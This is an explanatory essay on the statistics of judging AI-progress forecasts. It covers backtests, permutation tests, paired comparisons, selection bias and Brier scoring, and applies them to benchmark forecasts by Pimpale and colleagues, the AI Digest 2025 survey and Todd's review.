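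A backtest from a single date is therefore weak evidence about a method's usual accuracy. Suppose a good method forecasts within an acceptable margin of error from 70 per cent of starting dates, and a poor one from 40 per cent. One success favours the good method by odds of 1.75 to 1. Five successes from independent dates would favour it by about 16 to 1, but with yearly forecasts, this would require at least five years of later data.

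*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. Each predicted score is an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

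As a test, the trend line as it stood at the start of September 2024 was extended forward, and it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The date was chosen as the most pessimistic one, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new record after that was a reasoning model. The small miss is encouraging because the trend came close even from an unfavourable starting date. But these record-setting models all reflect the same change in technique, so they amount to little more than one test, and a date chosen to be unfavourable can't show how large the typical miss would be.

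An interval around a fitted trend also omits the chance that the trend will change. Ho and colleagues used their program to look for a change and found one in April 2024, when yearly growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. A forecast using the old slope would have been about 0.34 units too low after a year, or half a year of progress at the new rate. The evidence for a break is uncertain, because the same program also detected accelerations in an average of 38 per cent of simulated histories without one. Even if the break was real, one break in about three years gives little information about how often they happen. If breaks occur independently at a constant rate, a 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from about one in 120 years to nearly two a year.

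With combined scores, a strict backtest also requires re-estimating every model's capability using only the results published by the forecast date. Otherwise, a benchmark released in 2025 can change the capability estimate of a 2023 model and leak later information into a forecast dated 2024.

### When random splits are the right test

Random splits suit a different task, filling in missing scores for existing models. The 1,324 scores in the *Rosetta Stone* data fill only 19 per cent of the table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Anyone estimating a missing score will have the model's other scores and its siblings' scores. Holding out whole families would remove this information and make the method look worse than it is in actual use. In the family example, the R-squared of 0.47 is the right figure for predicting one missing sibling.

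Ho and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation on individual scores and got an R-squared of 0.86, with an RMSE of about 10 points. Replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent gave almost the same R-squared, 0.87. Dates seem to matter little for this task if a new model already has some scores, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos found with new releases.

The scores hidden to test a method should resemble the scores that are actually missing, which are not a random sample. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark is only useful for comparing models while they are neither too weak nor too strong for it, and that rapid progress keeps this period short. Evaluators therefore have little reason to run old models on new, hard benchmarks or new models on old, easy ones. Suppose a method has an RMSE of 12 points on hard benchmarks and 4 on easy ones. If the known scores are evenly divided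 between the two, hiding scores at random gives an overall RMSE of 8.9. If 80 per cent of the missing scores are on hard benchmarks, the RMSE across all the missing scores is 10.9. The evaluator can correct for this by hiding more scores from hard benchmarks or giving their errors more weight.

The same fitted line can also have two uses that need different tests. Ho and colleagues used a random 60 per cent of the models with METR time horizons to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and it predicted the other 40 per cent with an R-squared of 0.85. The line can reasonably estimate the horizon of an untested model similar to those in the data. Ho and colleagues also used it to translate their capability trend into a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. That forecast requires a capability of about 4.4, but the best model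 in their table has 2.65, so a random split among existing models cannot test the line that far out.

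## Testing a forecasting method against chance and choosing between methods

Even on a well-chosen split, a method that has learned nothing will sometimes do well by luck. Evaluators need to know how often luck alone would produce a result as good as theirs. If they tried several methods and kept the best, they also need to account for that selection.

### What guessing would score

Suppose a method predicts whether each of 38 independent models will pass a threshold. If it guesses by tossing a coin, its accuracy has a standard error of √(0.25/38), or 8.1 percentage points, and it gets between 13 and 25 predictions right (34 to 66 per cent) in about 97 per cent of samples. Under the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a method therefore needs at least 26 correct predictions to be judged better than guessing. A method with a true accuracy of 55 per cent reaches 26 only about 7 per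 cent of the time. A method needs a true accuracy of about 73 per cent to do so 80 per cent of the time.

The number of cases needed to detect a true accuracy d above one half, with an 80 per cent chance of success (80 per cent power), is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/d².

A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from one half to be significant at the 5 per cent level. For about four out of five samples to reach that threshold, the method's true success rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. Telling a success rate of 55 per cent from 50 per cent therefore takes about 784 cases, and telling 60 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 196.

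Guessing can be right more than half the time. If 70 per cent of models pass the threshold, a method that always predicts a pass is right 70 per cent of the time, so a forecasting method must be right more often than that to do better than guessing.

### Why the binomial test misleads

The binomial test calculates how often coin tosses would give at least as many right answers as the method did. It is valid for a fixed predictor and independent test cases, but in cross-validation every test case also helps train the predictors for the other folds. Suppose the stronger models in one collection happen to have longer names. A method that uses name length will learn this chance pattern from the training folds and find it again in the test fold, so many of its predictions will be right together. If the pattern differs between folds in another collection, many will be wrong together. Accuracy on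 pure noise therefore varies more than it would if each prediction were a coin toss.

Even a weak correlation between cases raises the chance that a useless method will look significantly better than guessing. If the results on any two of the 38 models have a correlation of 0.03, the design effect is 2.1, and that chance rises from the intended 2.5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Ali and Olivetti, in *Classification-based Tests for Neuroimaging Data Analysis*, simulated datasets of 10 to 100 cases, some with no difference between the two classes. In small samples, the binomial test's false positive rate exceeded the intended 5 per cent and rose with the number of folds. The test also missed fewer real differences than the permutation test described below, but this is weak evidence in its favour because any test will detect more real differences if the analyst accepts more false positives.

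The error can also go the other way. Suppose two classes are the same size and the rule is to predict the more common class among the remaining cases. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, this rule gets every case wrong because holding out a case puts its class in the minority. A binomial test on these results would appear to give overwhelming evidence of a reversed signal.

### The permutation test

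A permutation test replaces the coin with the analyst's own procedure, run on data in which any link between inputs and outcomes has been destroyed. It has these steps:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real data, including any tuning and the cross-validation, and record the score.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the models and leave the inputs where they are.
3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled data and record the score.
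4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as good as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

If 29 of the 999 shuffled scores match or beat the real one, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. We add 1 to both numbers because the real data count as one of the possible arrangements.

The shuffled runs have the same overlapping training sets and biases as the real one, so the comparison is still fair. On Austin and colleagues' random data, penalised logistic regression had an average leave-one-out AUC of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.13. An AUC of 0.5 from that procedure would be about two standard deviations above the average for noise, but a binomial test or a comparison with the usual chance level would not detect any signal.

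A permutation test assumes that, if the inputs are useless, every assignment of outcomes to models is equally likely. AI models break this assumption in two ways. First, benchmark scores rise over time and shuffling removes this trend, so a method that only predicts higher scores for newer models will pass easily. The evaluator can shuffle scores only among models released in the same quarter, which keeps most of the trend and tests whether the inputs help predict scores beyond what the release date does. Second, models from one family have similar scores. If an input is the same for the whole family, such as the developer's name, the evaluator has to shuffle whole families. Three families of equal size can be arranged in only six ways, so the p-value cannot be below 1/6.

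A small p-value shows that the result would be unusual if inputs and outcomes were unrelated, but the method may still be barely better than guessing, or worse than a straight trend line. The p-value is also not the probability that the method is useless, although *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification*, by Steinert, Ruf and colleagues, describes it that way. Suppose that 10 of every 100 methods researchers try have real skill, the other 90 are useless, and the test detects 30 per cent of the skilful ones. At the 5 per cent level, it will flag on average 3 skilful methods and 4.5 useless ones, so 60 per cent of the significant results will be false.

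A large p-value doesn't show that a method is useless. Steinert and colleagues predicted students' answers to one physics question from their other answers. With 25 students, the method scored close to guessing and the p-value was above 0.10, but with 50 it did almost as well as with all 515.

### Comparing two methods on the same cases

Most evaluators want to know which of two methods is better, and small datasets are less of a handicap for that comparison. Two methods often make large errors on the same cases, as both forecasts did on model H in the first example. In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts one method's loss from the other's for each case and averages the differences, so the difficulty the methods share cancels out.

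Let the losses of both methods have standard deviation s and correlation c across n independent cases. The standard error of the average difference is

s × √(2(1 − c)/n).

If s is 80 and c is 0.8, the standard error on 38 models is 8.2. Comparing the methods on two separate sets of 38 models would give 18.4. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error as much here as using five times as many models would. The gain is smaller when the methods work in very different ways, because then c is lower.

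For yes-or-no predictions, only the cases on which two methods disagree help show which is better. Suppose method A is right on 27 of 38 models and method B on 22, a lead of 13 percentage points. They are both right on 21 and both wrong on 10, so A alone is right on 6 and B alone on 1. If the methods were equally good, each of these 7 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would occur 12.5 per cent of the time, so the lead is only weak evidence that A is better.

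Paired cases can still be dependent. One method may do better on all the models from one family, or all the models tested after the same date, for the same reason. In that case, the evaluator should average the differences within each family or date and treat those averages as the data. Training sets in cross-validation also still overlap, so a paired comparison there needs the corrections for repeated splits.

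### The best of several methods

Because of selection bias, an evaluator who tries several methods and reports the error of the best one will usually understate its error. The method with the lowest error may be better than the others, but it has probably also been luckier.

If six methods are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve, the one that scores best looks 1.27 standard errors better than it is, on average. In the running example, the estimate of a mean squared error of 103 has a standard error of about 24, so the best-scoring of six such methods would appear to have an error of 73, a bias of 30. Testing the methods on the same cases reduces this bias because the errors in their estimates are then correlated. A correlation of 0.8 multiplies the bias by √(1 − 0.8), which lowers it from 30 to 14. The bias is also smaller when one method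 is much better than the rest, because that method would have scored best without luck.

The number of attempts includes every setting, input and scoring rule that the analyst tried before choosing one. Rao, Fung and Rosales, in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation*, showed how much trying many variants can inflate measured accuracy. They assigned random labels to 100 cases, so every classifier's true accuracy was 50 per cent. They then generated up to a million variants of one classification method and picked the one with the highest leave-one-out accuracy.

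| Variants tried | Expected luck of the best, in standard errors | Accuracy expected from coin tosses | Best accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% | 61.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5% | 69.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 74.3% | 85.6% |

The third column uses the binomial standard error for 100 cases, which is 5 points. The accuracies in the last column are consistently higher. A standard error of about 7.5 points fits them much better, for the same reason that the binomial test fails.

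### Nested selection and fresh test sets

The remedy is to measure the winner's error on cases that had no part in choosing it. Nested selection does this by repeating the choice inside cross-validation. With six methods, 38 models and five folds, the steps are:

1. Set aside one fold of 7 or 8 models.
2. Cross-validate all six methods on the other 30 or 31 models, and choose the one with the lowest error.
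3. Fit the chosen method to those 30 or 31 models and record its errors on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat this for every fold and average the errors.

With five inner folds, this takes 155 fits. Every model still serves as a test case, but each choice of method rests on fits to only about 24 models, so it may be slightly worse than a choice based on all 38. Different folds may also choose different methods. The final figure is the error of the whole procedure of choosing and fitting, not of any one of the six methods. Steinert and colleagues found that nested cross-validation was almost unbiased when repeated with different random splits, and they recommend combining it with a permutation test.

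Alternatively, the researcher can set aside 8 of the 38 models as a fresh test set, choose a method using the other 30, and test only the chosen method on the 8. This is simple and easy for others to check, but it leaves fewer models for choosing the method. The resulting error estimate has no selection bias, but its standard deviation is about 52 units. For six equally good methods with independent estimates, the lowest cross-validated error is typically 34 units from the true error, counting both its bias and its scatter. The biased estimate is therefore closer to the truth on average, although it nearly always makes the method look better than it is. Nested selection usually makes better use of 38 models than setting aside 8 for testing.

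A test set is also fresh only for its first use. If the chosen method does badly on the 8 test models and the researcher goes back to try another, those models have become part of the selection. Models that don't exist yet are harder to misuse in this way. Researchers who publish forecasts before new models are released get a fresh test set without holding back any training data, but they have to wait for the releases.

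### Six methods on 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues used both kinds of test. They first compared six methods of predicting a model's benchmark score in a backtest, then published forecasts. Two of the methods predict the score directly with an S-shaped curve, one from the model's release date and the other from the computing power used to train it. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from either the date or the computing power, then convert that measure into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The general measure is either a single number summarising the model's scores on many benchmarks or its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

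The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, none of which tests agents. Pimpale and colleagues ran three expanding-window tests. They scored the forecasts only on frontier models, the best of their time, because they wanted to know how good the best AI systems would be. Scoring only these models leaves few test cases and favours forecasts that are slightly too high, since a model is more likely to count as the best if noise has raised its score.

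The root mean squared errors of the six methods, with scores running from 0 to 1, were 0.082, 0.095, 0.105, 0.119, 0.125 and 0.197. Six averages can't show on their own which differences are real, but it is possible to work out how many independent cases each difference would need. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of two methods on the same case. The covariance between their sum and their difference equals the variance of e₁ minus the variance of e₂. If the methods are equally accurate, the sum and the difference are therefore uncorrelated, and an evaluator can test for that. Pitman and Morgan proposed this test in 1939. If the errors average zero, F is the ratio of the two mean squared errors and ρ is the correlation between e₁ and e₂, the size of the correlation to be tested is

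r = (F − 1)/√((F + 1)² − 4ρ²F).

For each method, the table gives the number of independent cases needed for the observed difference from the best method to be significant at the 5 per cent level, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

| Method's error | Mean squared error relative to the best | Cases needed if the errors are unrelated | Cases needed if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 1.34 | 180 | 68 |
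| 0.105 | 1.64 | 66 | 27 |
| 0.119 | 2.11 | 31 | 14 |
| 0.125 | 2.32 | 25 | 12 |
| 0.197 | 5.77 | 9 | 6 |

The backtest has far fewer independent cases than forecasts. Suppose each of the three tests produced 20 errors, from three or four leading models on six benchmarks. If the errors within a test have a correlation of 0.5, their squares have a correlation of 0.25, and the 60 errors are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 22.

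With 10 independent cases, only the method with an error of 0.197 is clearly worse than the best method, which has an error of 0.082. With 22, the methods at 0.119 and 0.125 would also be clearly worse, but only if their errors are closely correlated with the best method's. The methods at 0.095 and 0.105 would not differ significantly from the best under any of these assumptions. These comparisons overstate the evidence for the best method because it was chosen after the errors were known.

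The five lowest errors could all come from equally good methods. They average 0.105, with a standard deviation of 0.018. With 12 independent cases, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.021 if the methods' errors were uncorrelated and about 0.013 if their correlation ρ were 0.8. The actual spread is not unusual in either case.

A stricter analysis counts each of the three tests as one case. If two methods are equally good, each has an even chance of winning any test, so one or the other will win all three in a quarter of such backtests. For that probability to fall below 5 per cent, there would have to be six tests, all won by the same method.

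Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that predicts Elo rating from release date and then benchmark score from Elo rating, partly because developers often don't publish how much computing power went into their best models. The backtest supports avoiding the worst method but gives no strong reason to prefer the chosen method to its closest rivals, so the availability of data is a good reason to choose among them.

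### The forecasts for early 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts of how well the best AI agents would do in January 2026. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning the effort developers put into prompts, tools and scaffolds to improve a model's performance.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2024 and 2025. For low elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, the closest match is a run of current models described in Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). All the models used the same simple scaffold, which has no special tools and runs in a minimal environment, according to SWE-bench.

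| Benchmark and elicitation | Best score, end of 2024 | Forecast for January 2026 | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 71.7% | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, low | | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Cybench, high | 35% | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench, low | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

On all three benchmarks, the forecast was closer to the actual score than the best score from the end of 2024 was. Its skill score against this baseline, based on squared error, is 0.56 for SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, 0.88 for Cybench and 0.41 for RE-Bench. But this baseline is easy to beat when scores are rising this fast.

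The low-elicitation comparisons are inexact. The top model on the simple SWE-bench scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5, ran at a high reasoning setting, whereas the forecast assumed no extra computing power for answering. Some of the 23 points therefore come from a change in what a "simple" agent does. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they fitted nearly all their curves to models from before the shift to long reasoning, and some of the team thought this made the forecasts too cautious.

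They also forecast a score of 55 per cent on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, with low elicitation. No result exactly matches the forecast's conditions. *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results, lists an 89 per cent success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in single attempts at 35 of the tasks. Its score on all 40 would be between 78 and 90 per cent, depending on the other five. Anthropic also reports 76.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on 37 tasks and with ten attempts at each. The forecast was too low by any of these measures, but the size of the error depends on which tasks are counted and how many attempts are allowed.

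The RE-Bench result of 1.13 is also uncertain. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* instead scores METR's runs on the seven tasks as passes or failures. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4.5 does better than Gemini 3 Pro, passing 62 per cent of the time compared with 35 per cent.

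### When models reached the thresholds

The date forecasts came with 95 per cent intervals, which makes them easier to judge. With high elicitation, Pimpale and colleagues expected an agent to reach 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score was still 80.9 per cent in late February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 per cent, so an agent passed 90 per cent within the interval. But Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the simple scaffold, for which the forecast date for 90 per cent was January 2028, at least 16 months too late.

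On RE-Bench, a model passed the expert standard, a score of 1, about a year before the forecast date of December 2026. That was still inside the forecast's interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years, so it is hard to prove wrong.

The Cybench forecast was probably too late, even allowing for its interval. It predicted 90 per cent with high elicitation in December 2026, with an interval starting in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, available by February 2026, solved all 35 of the tasks that Anthropic runs. It would have needed to solve only one of the remaining five to reach 90 per cent of the full set.

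The SWE-bench results also leave it unclear what the forecast was predicting. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model often failed them, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. An agent that failed all of these faulty tasks could score at most about 84 per cent, so a forecast of 87 per cent could come true only if agents passed some of them. Later agents scored well above 84 per cent, so they must have passed many. Memorisation may have helped, because OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also reports a significant upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that month are not directly comparable.

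### How much one outcome can tell

A single outcome is weak evidence of a method's usual error. Suppose one evaluator thinks the method's errors have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, the best figure in the backtest, and another thinks it is 20 points. If errors follow a bell curve around zero, the 6-point miss on SWE-bench Verified favours the first evaluator by about 2 to 1. The 16-point miss on Cybench favours the second by 2 to 1, so the two cancel out. The 23-point miss with low elicitation favours the second by about 10 to 1. This miss is by far the most informative of the three, but its result is also the least comparable to the forecast.

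Multiplying the odds gives about 10 to 1 in favour of the larger error, but this assumes that the outcomes are independent. They are not, because the same shift to reasoning models raised scores on every benchmark. The direction of the misses is even weaker evidence. Three of the four forecasts in the table were too low, and even with independent outcomes, an unbiased method would produce at least three low forecasts out of four 31 per cent of the time.

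Other forecasts made at about the same time were similarly too high for SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress, predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The median answer in a survey of forecasters was 88 per cent for the end of the year. When different approaches all overshoot on one benchmark, the most likely explanation is something about that benchmark, such as its faulty tasks. In that case, the miss is only weak evidence about the curve from release date to Elo rating.

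These outcomes also can't show whether Pimpale and colleagues picked the right method, because they used only one of the six for their agent forecasts. Forecasts from all six would have allowed a paired comparison on the same results. The faulty tasks and the shift to reasoning models would have affected every method, so part of their effect would have cancelled out in the comparison.

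## Scoring people and AI systems that forecast AI progress

People who forecast AI progress by judgement have as few outcomes to learn from as analysts who fit curves. Hundreds of people can answer the same ten survey questions, but each question still has only one outcome. Many of the answers are probabilities of events, so they need a scoring method for probabilities.

### Two forecasters on one question

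The usual scoring rule for probability forecasts is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the noise floor, which is the same for every forecaster. The second is the forecaster's squared error. It is zero only when q = p, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

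Now suppose two forecasters say a and b. The difference between their scores is

(a − y)² − (b − y)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2y).

Only y is random, with mean p and variance p(1 − p). The difference therefore has

expected value (a − p)² − (b − p)² and variance 4(a − b)²p(1 − p).

If the second forecaster is perfect and the first is off by d, the expected difference is d² and its standard deviation is 2d√(p(1 − p)). For 80 per cent power, the expected difference again has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the number of independent questions needed is

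n = 2.8² × 4p(1 − p)/d².

Detecting the error of a forecaster who says 60 per cent when the true probability is 50 per cent takes 7.84 × 4 × 0.25/0.01 = 784 questions. If the forecaster says 80 per cent and the true probability is 90 per cent, it takes about 282, because outcomes vary less when an event is closer to certain. In both cases, detecting an error half as large takes four times as many questions.

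The figure of 784 is also the number of cases needed to tell a success rate of 55 per cent from a coin toss. If one forecaster says 60 per cent on every question and the other says 50 per cent, the first scores better whenever more than 55 per cent of the events happen. The test therefore has to show that the true rate, which is 50 per cent, is below 55 per cent.

In practice, both forecasters make errors. Suppose one typically misses the true probability by 10 points and the other by 15, and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Telling the two apart takes about 1,090 questions if their errors are uncorrelated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because they read the same evidence, it takes about 280.

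Metaculus, a platform where people publish forecasts and build up track records, simulated comparisons between forecasters under ideal conditions. It drew 1,000 true probabilities and an outcome for each, then compared a perfect forecaster with others whose log odds contained random noise. It used the log score and a paired t-test, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would typically turn a true 50 per cent into 38 or 62, and across all questions it shifted forecasts by an average of 6.5 percentage points. A forecaster with this much noise still beat the perfect one in about 24 per cent of contests with 50 questions. A forecaster with twice the noise won about 8 per cent of them.

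With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. Repeating the calculation above for the log score suggests that reaching 80 per cent power takes about 750 questions for the less noisy forecaster and 200 for the noisier one. These numbers assume that the questions are independent, which Metaculus points out can't be assumed in real tournaments.

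### Who wins a tournament

Large tournaments are worse at picking out the best forecaster than two-person contests suggest. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions whose true probabilities ran from 5 to 95 per cent. Each contestant missed every true probability by a fixed number of points, up or down at random. A contestant with 10-point errors beat one with 15-point errors 78 per cent of the time. By the variance formula, the lead would be statistically significant only about 13 per cent of the time.

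Aldous then entered 300 contestants with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

The reason is easiest to see when every true probability is 50 per cent. A perfect forecaster then scores exactly 25 in total, with no chance of good luck. A contestant with error d has an expected total of 25 + 100d² and a standard deviation of 10d. If that contestant is lucky by z standard deviations, the total is

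25 + 100d² − 10dz,

which is lowest when d = z/20. Among 300 contestants, the luckiest will be nearly 3 standard deviations better than expected. With z = 3, the best error to have is 15 points, and the winning score is 22.75. A field of 300 contains many contestants with errors of about that size, so one of them is likely to be lucky enough to win.

The paradox weakens when nobody is close to the truth. With errors from 15 to 45 points, more accurate contestants won more often, though the best few still won less often than most people would guess. The paradox also depends on contestants making independent errors. Aldous accepts that people who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction, so real contestants try fewer of the combinations of forecasts that could win by luck.

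Past tournaments also show that skill can last. Organisers of a series of geopolitical tournaments put each year's top performers, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. According to research Aldous quotes, these teams stayed accurate over hundreds of questions in the following two years. Testing them on new questions guarded against mistaking luck for skill, but few forecasters of AI progress have records that long.

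### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest, a group that explains AI developments to the public, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast AI progress by the end of that year. Epoch AI's review covers 421 forecasters, most of whom came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far from representative of the public. Participants could also add 80 per cent intervals, and the last column shows how many of these contained the result.

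| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 13 points too low on OSWorld. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3 per cent for OSWorld and later corrected it, so the coverage figure may be based on the lower score.

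The largest miss was 20 points, on Cybench. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suspects two causes. Some forecasters reasoned from how hard the tasks sounded instead of extending the trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they feared scrutiny. The second group may have judged the technology well but misjudged what developers would publish, and the score alone cannot distinguish that error from a misjudgment of the technology.

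The date of each forecast also affected its accuracy. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2 to about 24 per cent. Before the announcement, the median forecast was about 30 per cent below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10 per cent above. A forecaster who answered two weeks later than another could therefore look more skilful just from having seen the news.

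The intervals on the five benchmarks contained the result 81 per cent of the time on average, close to the intended 80. But the 130 intervals for Cybench were all checked against the same result. If all 130 people had given the same interval, coverage would have been either 0 or 100 per cent. The 684 intervals therefore show how widely forecasts spread around five results, but are weak evidence of how often these people's intervals would contain the result in other years.

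Some overconfidence is visible before the results are known. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90 per cent intervals on how AI would develop by 2027. On a question about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them.

The survey's forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58 per cent of the forecasters' intervals contained that figure. Forecasters also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

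Three yes-or-no questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent. If OpenAI had not raised the weapons rating, the same forecasts would have looked impressive, with an average of 0.12.

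### One fast year moves every benchmark

A new training technique can raise scores on all five benchmarks at once. Suppose the unexpected part of each benchmark's yearly gain (the "surprise") has a standard deviation of 10 points. One forecaster is unbiased, and an optimist adds 10 points to each of the unbiased forecasts. The optimist has the lower squared error whenever scores beat the unbiased forecasts by more than 5 points on average. The table shows how often this happens in two cases, one where the surprises are independent and one where half of their variance comes from a surprise common to all benchmarks in a year.

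| Questions | Optimist wins, independent surprises | Optimist wins, half the variance in common |
|---|---|---|
| 5 benchmarks, one year | 13% | 26% |
| 50 benchmarks, one year | under 0.1% | 24% |
| 5 benchmarks in each of five years | 0.6% | 7% |

When surprises are shared across benchmarks, using 50 benchmarks instead of 5 in a single year hardly helps identify the better forecaster. If either of two forecasters could be the unbiased one, the odds that the winner is unbiased are about 2.9 to 1 with 5 benchmarks and 3.1 to 1 with 50. Testing them on the same 5 benchmarks over five years raises the odds to more than 12 to 1.

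The same problem affects a comparison in the survey. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later. The group expecting them later scored slightly better, averaging 0.059 against −0.014, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI reports a p-value of 0.39 from a t-test and treats the groups as equally good.

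That test treats the forecasters as the sample. It accounts for the chance that a different set of respondents would have reversed the order on these same five results, but not for the chance that a year of faster or slower AI progress would have. Even a very small p-value would therefore not have shown which group forecasts better in general.

### Todd's review of 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

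Todd, a writer on AI, included personal forecasts in the review, some from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours passed in April 2026 |
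| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most panel members' but still far too low. Three of Todd's panel forecasts fell within the stated intervals, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

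The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to such a problem. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. This single outcome favours a forecaster who said 50 per cent over Todd by about 7 to 1, much more than a typical benchmark result would.

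Todd gives two reasons for the misses. The first is that progress had sped up in 2024, and many of the forecasts lay halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second is that Todd did not allow for how benchmark scores rise, where going from 2 to 4 per cent can be as large a step as going from 10 to 20. Both explanations can be checked against later forecasts.

The timing of the review makes forecasts that are too low easier to identify. A forecast for December 2026 can prove too low in July, if the score has already passed it, but it can't prove too high until December. Todd names one forecast that may end up too high, a median of $225 billion for leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026. The asymmetry is too small to explain the gap between a FrontierMath score of 94 per cent and a forecast of 32 per cent.

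### Direction and individual skill

The large number of forecasts that were too low is good evidence that AI progressed faster than most people expected between early 2025 and late 2026, but much weaker evidence about who forecasts well. When progress is fast, the ranking of groups by accuracy mostly reflects how much progress each group expected. If progress had stalled in 2025, the public and the superforecasters would probably have been more accurate than the company leaders, even though the reasoning behind each group's forecasts would have been the same.

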